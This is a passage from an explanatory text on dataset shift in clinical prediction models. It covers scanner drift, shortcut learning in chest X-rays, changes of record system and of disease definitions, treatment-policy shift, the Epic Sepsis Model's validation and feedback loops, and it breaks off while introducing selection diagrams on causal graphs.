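Imaging researchers usually try to remove acquisition differences beforehand by aligning the images, converting them to a common resolution and standardising their brightness, but this isn't always enough. *The silent trial* reports that a model for obstructed kidneys in small children performed much worse when researchers ran it on new patients. The new images looked different even after the same cropping and normalisation. The children were also younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The researchers suspected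 that all three changes contributed to the drop. Adding age and side to the model's inputs improved the AUROC only slightly.

### Scores from a new scanner

A new scanner can make a model's decision threshold wrong while leaving its ranking of patients intact. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, using a neural network that scores mammograms for signs of breast cancer. They set the threshold for a suspicious score so that sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 British screening cases from one make of scanner (Hologic), then applied it to images from three other makes. The network maintained its AUROC on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially on each. The worst results were on images from an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, where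 Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295.

Their correction uses unlabelled images from the new scanner and no diagnoses. It replaces each new score s with the score found at the same percentile on the old scanner:

$$s'=F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big)$$

Here F(s) is the share of images that score s or less. If the threshold flagged the top 20% of images from the old scanner, after the correction it will also flag the top 20% from the new one. The correction raised Youden's index on the Giotto scanner from 0.295 to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, it largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but the index hardly moved (from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640, respectively), since a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The correction worked with as few as 250 cases from the new scanner. The researchers also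 simulated a software update that sharpened the images of an existing scanner. The update suddenly upset the balance, and the correction soon restored it.

The formula keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't help a model that no longer ranks patients well. It also assumes that both scanners serve similar patients. That was roughly true in these data, where 1.8% to 2.5% of the images in each set showed cancer. If the new scanner were used in a clinic for women with breast lumps, many more images would show cancer, but the correction would still flag only the top 20% and could miss many of the cancers.

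Roschewitz and colleagues found similar results for the balance on microscope images of tissue, where different staining caused the shift. It is less clear how often a change of scanner does this much damage in other kinds of imaging. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, observed that the problem was well known but that nobody had studied it systematically across imaging methods and diagnostic tasks.

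### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Differences in image acquisition do more harm when they are associated with disease in the training data. If the data come from two hospitals with different equipment and different shares of sick patients, the causal graph contains a fork: image appearance ← hospital → disease. Ordinary fitting uses the resulting association between image appearance and disease as it would any other. Image appearance then becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the development data only because of how those data arose.

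The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUROC on images not used to train it.

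| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two single-hospital networks each did worse at the other hospital than at their own. The network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but at each hospital it did only about as well as the network trained there alone. Its apparent advantage came from ranking patients at different hospitals against each other. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUROC of 0.861.

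To do this, a network must recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the tokens weren't necessary, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

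Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai were taken on the inpatient wards or in the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two places used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

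To test whether the pneumonia networks were also recognising the hospital, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. With 5% at each, the AUROC was 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the two together but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is strong evidence of a shortcut. The fall in Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 is weaker evidence, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, so pooling the data did no visible harm there, but the score of 0.931 was misleading.

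### Shortcuts in covid-19 detection

The covid-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. In 2020 many researchers trained networks to distinguish X-rays of covid patients from X-rays of other people, but took the two groups of images from different collections, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal publication 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 images of covid patients, taken largely from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 NIH images. The second came from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

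Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the first dataset. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer shortcuts in data from one region. But even in that data, the images with and without covid came from separate collections, made at different times.

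DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. The network might have been too complex, but simpler ones failed as badly. The two datasets might also have defined covid differently. The published images probably showed visible lung damage, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But a performance gap remained even when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid.

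The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image and its corners. Such maps can mislead, so the researchers tested them by editing images without changing the lungs. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers of a patient with covid and one without. The predicted odds of covid rose about a million-fold for the patient without covid and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. Moving one patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the covid images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These figures describe single images, so they don't give an average effect.

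A shortcut can also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in both datasets. If covid is more common in men at both places, a network that has learned to recognise men will pass an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung. X-rays that show one often also show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital but would miss undiagnosed patients.

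The covid networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that the choice of network had limited impact, while better data had a sizeable one. The researchers' main advice was that every hospital in a study should supply patients both with and without the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this emphasis on data. It tested whether networks trained to respond to one image property, such as sharpness, could separate covid patients from others. Sharpness and contrast each revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated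 by medical professionals. One of the three was the Spanish covid collection, so a dataset without these two shortcuts may still contain others, such as markers or posture.

Data can vary even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a covid X-ray network. Its AUROC was 0.76 on its original dataset, collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that ran to January 2022.

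Newer methods have not eliminated the problem. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) still describes imaging models as often failing across hospitals, scanners and protocols. The review covers more than 82 studies, all on causal remedies, so it can't show how often current imaging models fail in general. It also notes that researchers still judge models mostly by measures such as AUROC, which don't directly show whether a model relies on the disease or on something that accompanies it. A later section describes training methods meant to suppress shortcuts.

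### A change of record system

New software can change health record data, as a new scanner can change images. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The change gave every measurement a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. Each code is a separate input to a model that uses raw records, so if the model was trained before 2008, its heart rate input would be empty for every later patient.

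The hospital's records form MIMIC-III, one of the most widely used public datasets in medical machine learning. To protect patients, its curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the 22nd century, so most researchers could not train on earlier years and test on later ones. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to see the real years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict whether the patient would die during the stay. Their inputs were 181 coded laboratory results and vital signs, plus sex and race. For each test year, they retrained every model on all earlier years.

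They then repeated this with grouped inputs. Using clinical knowledge, they sorted the 181 codes into 68 concepts, converted the values to common units and averaged them. The old and new heart rate codes became one input. Three blood sugar codes, which differed only in whether the sample was a finger prick, serum or whole blood, were also combined into one. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one.

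| Model | Raw codes | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that also models missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping raw codes into concepts reduced the loss in AUROC for all four models. It also raised their average AUROC over the years, from 0.64 to 0.81 for logistic regression and from 0.76 to 0.85 for the random forest. The pattern was similar but milder when the models predicted which patients would stay longer than three days. For that task, the random forest's largest fall in AUROC was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with concepts.

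Yearly retraining was a poor substitute because patients recorded in the old system still dominated the training data after 2008. Among the models using raw codes, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new records. Automatically grouping codes by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. Statistically compressing the 181 inputs worked worse than leaving them unchanged.

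The usual random split would have hidden much of the drop in performance, because it puts records from both systems into the training and test data. With raw codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on a random split and 0.76 when the researchers tested it on future years. With clinical concepts, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

Grouping works because codes 211 and 220045 both record heart rate. The modeller doesn't need to know how the patients or the treatments changed, only which codes match. The drawback is that the 68 concepts suit one hospital's two systems, and another hospital would have to work with clinicians to make its own list. The study also doesn't cover shifts in which the codes stay the same but their meaning changes.

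### When the meaning changes

When the definition of a disease changes, there may be no table for converting between the old and new definitions. Butler and colleagues use the term "definition-level shift" for a change in what a medical term refers to, and they class it separately from changes in measurement. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The older Sepsis-2 criteria relied on signs of inflammation, while the newer Sepsis-3 criteria rely on signs that organs are failing.

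Suppose that of 100 patients with an infection, 60 meet the old criteria for sepsis, 40 meet the new ones and 30 meet both. A model that predicts the old definition perfectly will flag 60 patients. Under the new definition, 30 of those are false alarms, and the model misses 10 of the 40 patients with sepsis. Changing the model's inputs can't fix this, because the errors come from the label it was trained to predict. The remedy is to relabel the old records with the new criteria and retrain the model, which is possible only if those records contain the measurements the new criteria need.

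Changes to coding rules can cause a similar loss. Covid-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A modeller can merge the new covid code into pneumonia to match the old records, but separating covid from other pneumonia in the old records is much harder and may be impossible without test results.

The meaning of an input can also change. In the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, which Butler and colleagues describe, a more sensitive test moves patients from one cancer stage to another even though their health and treatment stay the same. In an invented example with 200 patients, the new test finds that 20 of the 100 early-stage patients have small tumours elsewhere in the body, so doctors reclassify them as late-stage.

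| | Before the new test | After the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 80 of 100 survive (80%) | 70 of 80 survive (88%) |
| Late stage | 30 of 100 survive (30%) | 40 of 120 survive (33%) |
| All patients | 110 of 200 survive | 110 of 200 survive |

Survival improves in both stages even though no patient lives longer. An existing model that uses stage as an input would then predict too many deaths in each stage.

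Labels can also differ between hospitals at the same time. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, which can happen when centres use different grading scales or have less experienced labellers. They see no clear solution other than reconciling the labels or relabelling some of the data. The pneumonia study probably contains an example. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sources. Zech and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference in pneumonia rates (34.2% against 1.2%), along with Mount Sinai's sicker patients. If so, some of the drop in performance between hospitals came from different definitions of pneumonia, and removing every metal token from the images would not fix that part.

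### Ink on the skin

Skin markings in photographs of moles are harder to classify than metal tokens. Dermatologists often mark the skin in ink next to a mole they consider suspicious, for instance before removing it. In a hypothetical clinic's photographs of 1,000 moles, 100 of the moles are melanomas, and ink appears beside 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the 900 harmless moles. A mole with ink then has a 47% risk of being a melanoma (80 of 170), compared with 2.4% for a mole without ink (20 of 830).

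Now suppose a second and a third clinic also have 100 melanomas per 1,000 moles, but the second marks every mole before photographing it and the third marks none. If the model used only the ink, it would predict about 470 melanomas per 1,000 moles at the second clinic and about 24 at the third. A real network would also use the mole's appearance, which would reduce these errors, but the ink would still make its predictions too high at the second clinic and too low at the third.

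Cropping the ink out of every picture removes real information about the patient. Unlike a metal token, which only shows which side is left, the ink reflects a dermatologist's suspicion. That suspicion may rest on facts the photograph doesn't show, such as a mole that has grown in the last month or a family history of melanoma. In causal terms, the disease affects what the dermatologist sees and hears, this affects the dermatologist's suspicion, and the suspicion leads to the ink, so the association between ink and disease is partly genuine.

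Whether the training pictures should include dermatologists' ink marks depends on how the model will be used. If a family doctor photographs a mole before any specialist has seen it, there will be no ink, and a model that learned to rely on ink will underestimate the risk. If the model is supposed to give a second opinion after a dermatologist's examination, ink in the picture reveals the first opinion, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. In both cases the training pictures should have no ink. If the aim is to combine the dermatologist's judgement with the picture, it would be better to record that judgement as a separate input, such as a rating of suspicion, so that the modeller can check how it relates to melanoma at each clinic. That relation would still vary, because a cautious dermatologist marks more harmless moles than a confident one.

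## Changes in treatment, admission and test ordering

A hospital's records show what happened to patients after doctors had decided whom to admit, test and treat. They don't show what would have happened to the same patients under other decisions. If T is the treatment a patient gets, the risk that an ordinary model learns for patients with inputs x is an average over the treatments doctors chose for them:

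$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_t P(Y=1\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid x)$$

The first factor in the sum is the risk for a patient with inputs x who gets treatment t, which depends on the disease and on how well the treatment works. The second factor, P(t|x), is the hospital's treatment policy, meaning how often its doctors choose treatment t for such patients. A policy shift is a change in clinicians' rules for treating, admitting or testing patients. When P(t|x) changes, P(Y|x) usually changes too, even if the patients, the disease and the drugs stay the same. This is a form of concept shift, and it may not be detectable from the inputs alone.

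### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of a model learning a hospital's policy involves pneumonia. In 1997, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting death from the disease, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible models for HealthCare* (2015). As Subbaswamy and colleagues explain, the original purpose was to decide which patients to admit, but the training data came from patients already in hospital. Among them, people with asthma died less often than others because the hospital was more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model therefore learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. If used for triage, it would have rated them as safer to send home.

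Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without.

| | In intensive care | Elsewhere in the hospital | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 die (5%) | 20 of 100 die (20%) | 65 of 1,000 die (6.5%) |
| No asthma | 8 of 200 die (4%) | 80 of 800 die (10%) | 88 of 1,000 die (8.8%) |

Asthmatics have the higher risk both in intensive care and outside it but the lower risk overall, because 90% of them go to intensive care and only 20% of other patients do. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A model given asthma status but not intensive care admission will predict a risk of 6.5% for asthmatics and 8.8% for everyone else. Both predictions are correct for this hospital, and testing on a random hold-out set would confirm them.

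Suppose a second hospital sends only 20% of asthmatics to intensive care, the same share as for other patients. Of 1,000 asthmatics, 10 of the 200 in intensive care die and 160 of the 800 elsewhere die, so their risk is 17%. The model still predicts 6.5%. It also ranks asthmatics below other patients, although they are now about twice as likely to die, so both calibration and discrimination suffer. The odds correction for label shift would not fix the ranking.

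In the causal graph, asthma affects death both directly and through intensive care (asthma → intensive care → death). The arrow from asthma to intensive care represents the admission policy, which differs between the hospitals. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that if the records had included intensive care, a model predicting death from both asthma and intensive care would not have depended on that policy. This would not completely solve the triage problem, because nobody knows on arrival whether the patient will go to intensive care. A later section works out which stable predictions can be made from the numbers in the table.

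The doctors' reasons for choosing patients also matter. Suppose they pick the 200 non-asthmatics for intensive care by how ill they look, which the records don't include. If the hospital adds enough beds to take 500, the extra 300 will be less ill than the first 200, so the death rate in intensive care will fall. The 500 patients left outside will be the healthiest, so the death rate there will fall too. Both figures in the "no asthma" row will then be out of date, even if intensive care helps each patient exactly as much as before. A model that includes the treatment is therefore stable only if the records contain the facts that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

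Even then, the records can't show how asthmatics would do at home. The 20% risk in the table is for patients receiving hospital care, but a triage model needs the risk for patients who are sent home, and the data include none of them.

### Risk with treatment and risk without it

Treatment also changes over time within one health system. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a 2020 study in which Pate, van Staa and Emsley found that a cardiovascular risk model became substantially miscalibrated over the years. Finlayson and colleagues think the best explanation is the spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol.

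In a made-up example, a model developed before statins predicts a ten-year risk of 20% for a group of patients. Years later, half of such patients take a drug that cuts their risk by a quarter, to 15%. The group's average risk is now 17.5%, so the model overestimates it. The obvious fix is to recalibrate the model to predict 17.5%.

Whether recalibration is the right repair depends on what the prediction is for. A health service planning how many heart attacks it will have to treat needs the recalibrated risk of 17.5%. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to a new patient needs the risk without it, which is still 20%. If the rule is to treat anyone whose risk is at least 20%, recalibration would put this patient below the threshold, and they would go without the drug because it had lowered other patients' risk.

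Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, propose predicting the second kind of risk directly. They write Y[a] for the outcome a patient would have under a course of action a, which can be "no treatment". A prediction of Y[a] is counterfactual because it concerns what would happen under that action, whatever doctors actually did. They developed such a model for measurements that change over time, such as a patient's laboratory results under a sequence of treatments. They found that the risk predictions of ordinary models were sensitive to the treatment policy in the training data, while those of their own model were not. As in the pneumonia example, the method requires records that contain the facts that influenced both treatment and outcome. Hospital records often don't, because doctors don't write down everything they act on.

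### What a test order reveals

A laboratory result in a patient's record means that somebody ordered the test, usually for a reason. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis or shock, so the order is evidence that the patient looks ill, even if the result is normal. The hour of the test and the time since the last one can also help with prediction. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of hospital records by Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in which the timing of an order was more useful for prediction than the result for most of the laboratory tests studied.

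Modellers often use this information deliberately, by adding an input that records whether each test took place. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Clinical Prediction Models*, call these measurement indicators a blessing and a curse. They help at the hospital where the model was developed because they reflect its staff's judgement, but they can make predictions worse at hospitals where staff order tests by different rules. Leaving them out doesn't always remove the information. If a modeller fills in every missing lactate result with the same typical value, a flexible model can learn to treat that value as "not tested".

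Staff at a single hospital may also change their test-ordering habits over time. If they did so two years after a model was introduced, the model could perform well in a check on its first year of new patients and still fail later.

A change in the timing of tests can make a model's predictions wrong even if nothing else changes. Suppose a hospital takes routine blood samples at 8 a.m. and night samples only from patients who worry the staff. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a night sample and 30 of them die, while 900 have only a morning sample and 27 of them die. A model that used only the time of the sample would predict a 30% risk for the first group and 3% for the second. The hospital then moves the routine samples to 5 a.m. so that results are ready for doctors' rounds, and the records count this as night. There are still 57 deaths, but the model now predicts 300. A real model would also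 use blood pressure and the lactate result from the sample, which would reduce the error. But someone who checked only the number of tests and whether the results looked normal would find no difference from the year before.

Subbaswamy and Saria measured the effect of such a change in an experiment for I-SPEC with partly artificial data. They used records of 24,787 intensive care patients from three hospitals in one network and trained a logistic regression on data from the first hospital to predict death. They added an invented input to 17 ordinary ones, which recorded whether laboratory tests were done in the morning or at night. They made morning tests associated with death at the first hospital and night tests associated with death at the third, with no association at the second. The model's median AUROC was 0.88 at the first hospital, 0.86 at the second and 0.80 at the third. The reversed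 association probably explains most of the drop, since another model that did not use the timing lost only 0.01 between the first hospital and the third. The size of the drop depends on how strong the researchers made the association, so the experiment can't show how much real differences in timing reduce performance.

Order sets can cause the same problem. An order set is a bundle of tests that a doctor can request together, for instance for every patient with chest pain. If a hospital adds lactate to a common order set, many patients will get the test without anyone suspecting shock, and Finlayson and colleagues warn that this may raise their risk scores artificially. Scores can also be artificially low at a hospital that seldom does a test the model relies on, because its patients will resemble the training hospital's untested patients, whose doctors had seen no cause for concern.

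Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give a formula that separates a change in test ordering from a change in the patients. Let Z be the facts doctors use to decide on a test, W the decision to order it, and V the remaining variables. Then

$$P(Z,W,V)=P(Z)\,P(W\mid Z)\,P(V\mid W,Z)$$

A shift in test ordering changes only the middle factor. But a test order is also an input, so a modeller might treat a change in ordering as covariate shift and allow the whole of P(X) to vary. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria searched for the covariate shift that would most harm a real diagnostic model's performance, and found a group of patients with a very different age distribution. When they let only test ordering vary, the age distribution stayed the same. The first search mostly shows which patients the model handles badly, while the second shows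 how much it depends on local ordering habits. Both searches are limited to the variation in the data. If a hospital gives the test to every patient with a certain condition, its records can't show how the model would perform on those patients without the test.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells hospitals electronic record software that includes a sepsis model, which alerts staff when an inpatient's estimated risk of sepsis passes a threshold. According to *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024), the model was developed on data from three health systems and has had mixed results elsewhere, in both accuracy and usefulness to doctors. At the time of the studies the paper reviews, hospitals could choose the alert threshold but had little opportunity to adapt the model to their own patients and standards of care. Changing the threshold changes the number of alerts, but it can't improve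 how well the model ranks patients by risk.

The best-known external validation of Epic's sepsis model comes from the University of Michigan, where Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. A later study of 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals examined how the result depends on timing (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research, gives the study's AUROC for different sets of predictions.

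| Predictions included | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the hospital stay | 0.87 (0.86 to 0.87) |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63) |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) |

The model looks very good when all its predictions are included, but it ranks patients no better than chance on only the predictions made before doctors began to act. An alert is of little use once the doctor has started treating sepsis, so the AUROC of 0.87 is almost no evidence of whether the model helps. The second figure, 0.62, is very close to the 0.63 from 2021.

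The researchers suspect that the model relies partly on signs in the record that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as the tests they have ordered. The table fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because sepsis also becomes more obvious as it progresses. Even a model that used only temperature and blood pressure would probably do better late in the illness than early. Separating the two explanations would require comparing patients who were equally ill at the time of the prediction but differed in whether their doctors had already ordered tests. If the researchers are right, the model would also be vulnerable to policy shift, because its accuracy would depend on how early and how often the local doctors order those tests.

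In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis model because of frequent false alerts associated with covid-19. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) explains that fever has a different relation to bacterial sepsis in covid patients than in most of the patients used to train the model. It cites a study of 24 hospitals in which alerts became more frequent as covid patients became more common. The increase in alerts is well documented, but the cause is less certain, because a hospital full of very ill people would produce more alerts even if the model were working correctly. The shift began with a new disease, but in the same months hospitals also changed which patients they admitted and how they treated them.

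A third possible cause of poor performance is the way the inputs are coded and collected. Epic's model isn't public, so researchers can't easily test this on the model itself. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) used the published list of its inputs to train new models on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of hospital records from Boston, and tested them on later years. Their AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over time. For models built the same way from the input list of another company, Dascena, it fell by only 0.02 to 0.05. A major cause was that American hospitals switched their diagnosis codes in 2015 from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). When the researchers removed diagnosis codes from Epic's inputs and retrained the models, the drop was 0.15 smaller. This shows that a model with these inputs can deteriorate badly, but not that Epic's own model did. The study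 also didn't account for retraining that hospitals might do.

Clinical practice can affect both the inputs of a sepsis model and the outcome it learns to predict. Researchers commonly date the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors took cultures or gave antibiotics. *AI Gone Astray* found that a change in how intensive care staff took samples for microbiology delayed the recorded onset of sepsis in the last years of the data. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about example cases, and concluded that the onset times used in training differ from when clinicians would recommend treatment. A model can therefore predict these onset times well and still give warnings at the wrong moment.

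Changes in billing can also change the label. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of what happened when the American public insurers, Medicare and Medicaid, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Almost immediately, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and cases recorded on admission rose 3.8-fold, while the reported death rate among patients with sepsis fell. Hospitals had probably begun to record sepsis in milder cases. A model trained on the earlier records would have learned to recognise a smaller and sicker group of patients.

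There is good evidence that Epic's model performed much worse at Michigan than its developer had claimed, and that this was mainly because the useful predictions are the early ones. Local ordering habits, coding and the definition of sepsis may also have contributed, but for this model that is still conjecture. The results above are for the first version of the model. Epic has since released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records.

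### When the model itself changes practice

Hospitals install risk models to change how doctors act. If a model does this, the records made after installation reflect a different treatment policy from the one in its training data. Saria and Subbaswamy warn that this can lead to dangerous feedback loops, in which a model changes practice and later models learn from the changed practice.

This also makes it hard to judge a model by its accuracy in use. Suppose a model classes 100 of 1,000 patients as at high risk of death (40%) and the other 900 as at low risk (5%), and both figures are correct before anyone uses it. The table compares two invented ways in which doctors might respond. In the first, they give the high-risk patients extra care, which lowers their risk to 10%. In the second, they stop offering the high-risk patients a demanding operation because they think these patients are unlikely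 to survive it. The operation would have helped many of them, so their risk rises to 60%.

| | Before use | Extra care for high-risk patients | No operation for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Deaths among 900 low-risk patients | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| All deaths | 85 | 55 | 105 |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The model that saves 30 lives appears to have become almost useless because doctors prevented most of the deaths it had correctly predicted. Use of the other model led to 20 additional deaths, and because those deaths count as correct predictions, that model appears to have improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call models of the second kind harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. The term covers any model whose use makes patients worse off without reducing its ability to rank them by risk.

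Calibration gives a better warning in this example, because the high-risk group's predicted 40% no longer agrees with the observed 10% or 60%. But it doesn't show why. An observed risk of 10% could mean that the extra care works or that the new patients were healthier from the start. Retraining on the new records would make both models well calibrated again but make things worse in both cases. The first model would predict a 10% risk for the 100 patients, doctors might then withdraw the extra care, and the risk would return to 40%. The second would predict a 60% risk, which would seem to justify not operating.

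If a model was perfectly calibrated before its introduction and stays that way on the same kinds of patients, then patients at each level of predicted risk are dying as often as before. On average, using the model has made no difference to their survival. That may be acceptable for a model that only helps a hospital plan its beds, but it is a poor result for one meant to save lives.

The pneumonia records contained the same kind of loop before any model existed, because doctors treated patients with asthma so successfully that asthma looked protective. A model that prompts such treatment adds to an effect already in the data. Cardiovascular models are an obvious place to look for this effect, since doctors use the models' risk estimates to decide who gets statins.

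A model's alerts can also change what doctors record, in ways that appear to confirm the alerts. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures. If the model uses such orders as inputs, the order will raise the patient's next score. If researchers date the onset of sepsis partly by the cultures, the alert can also make the recorded onset earlier.

Doctors may also rely on a model too much, which is called automation bias. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that it helped radiologists, but some later ones found that radiologists performed worse with it. If radiologists look less carefully at areas the software hasn't marked, they will miss some cancers there. Until those cancers are found another way, the records will list the women as healthy, so the software will seem to miss fewer cancers than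 it does.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that developers should treat a clinical model as an intervention, like a drug, and ask what effect its use has on patients. A good AUROC on old records doesn't show that effect, because it doesn't measure what doctors will do with the predictions. In the example above, total deaths show that one use of the model helps (55) and the other harms (105), but only because the table also gives the total without the model (85). A real hospital would need a comparable group of patients whose doctors did not see the predictions. It could get one by, for example, introducing the model only on randomly chosen wards.

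## Marking expected shifts on a causal graph

A list of the steps in producing the data that may differ between two hospitals helps a modeller decide what to do, and any step left off the list is assumed to be the same in both. Saying only that the hospitals differ doesn't help, because that is true of any two hospitals. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers readily list threats to applying a result elsewhere but seldom write down the assumptions under which it would carry over. They suggest this is partly because explicit assumptions are open to criticism. Their selection diagrams add these assumptions to a causal graph.

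The modeller first draws a causal graph of how the data arise. Each variable V has a mechanism, which is the distribution of V given its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph). For each mechanism that may differ between environments, the modeller adds a selection variable S, usually drawn as a square, with an arrow S → V. The value of S is only a label for the environment, such as "hospital 1" or "hospital 2". If no selection variable points to V, the modeller is assuming that V's mechanism is the same in every environment.

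Butler and colleagues give the example smoking → lung cancer → weight loss. Doctors screen people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and diagnose everyone else only after symptoms appear. Wider screening would find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight, so Butler and colleagues add the arrow screening policy → weight loss. Readers can dispute this specific claim. For example, if the model predicts diagnosed cancer, wider screening may also increase the number of diagnoses, and the graph would need a second arrow from the policy to the outcome.

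### Three ways a mechanism can change

An arrow from a selection variable to V normally allows V's mechanism to change in any way at all. Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish this from two narrower kinds of change. Suppose that at one hospital, a patient's recorded systolic blood pressure follows an invented formula in which sepsis and beta blocker are each 1 or 0:

$$\text{pressure}=130-30\cdot\text{sepsis}-20\cdot\text{beta blocker}+\text{noise}$$

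- In an arbitrary shift, the whole formula may change. At another hospital, the drug might lower blood pressure only in patients without sepsis.
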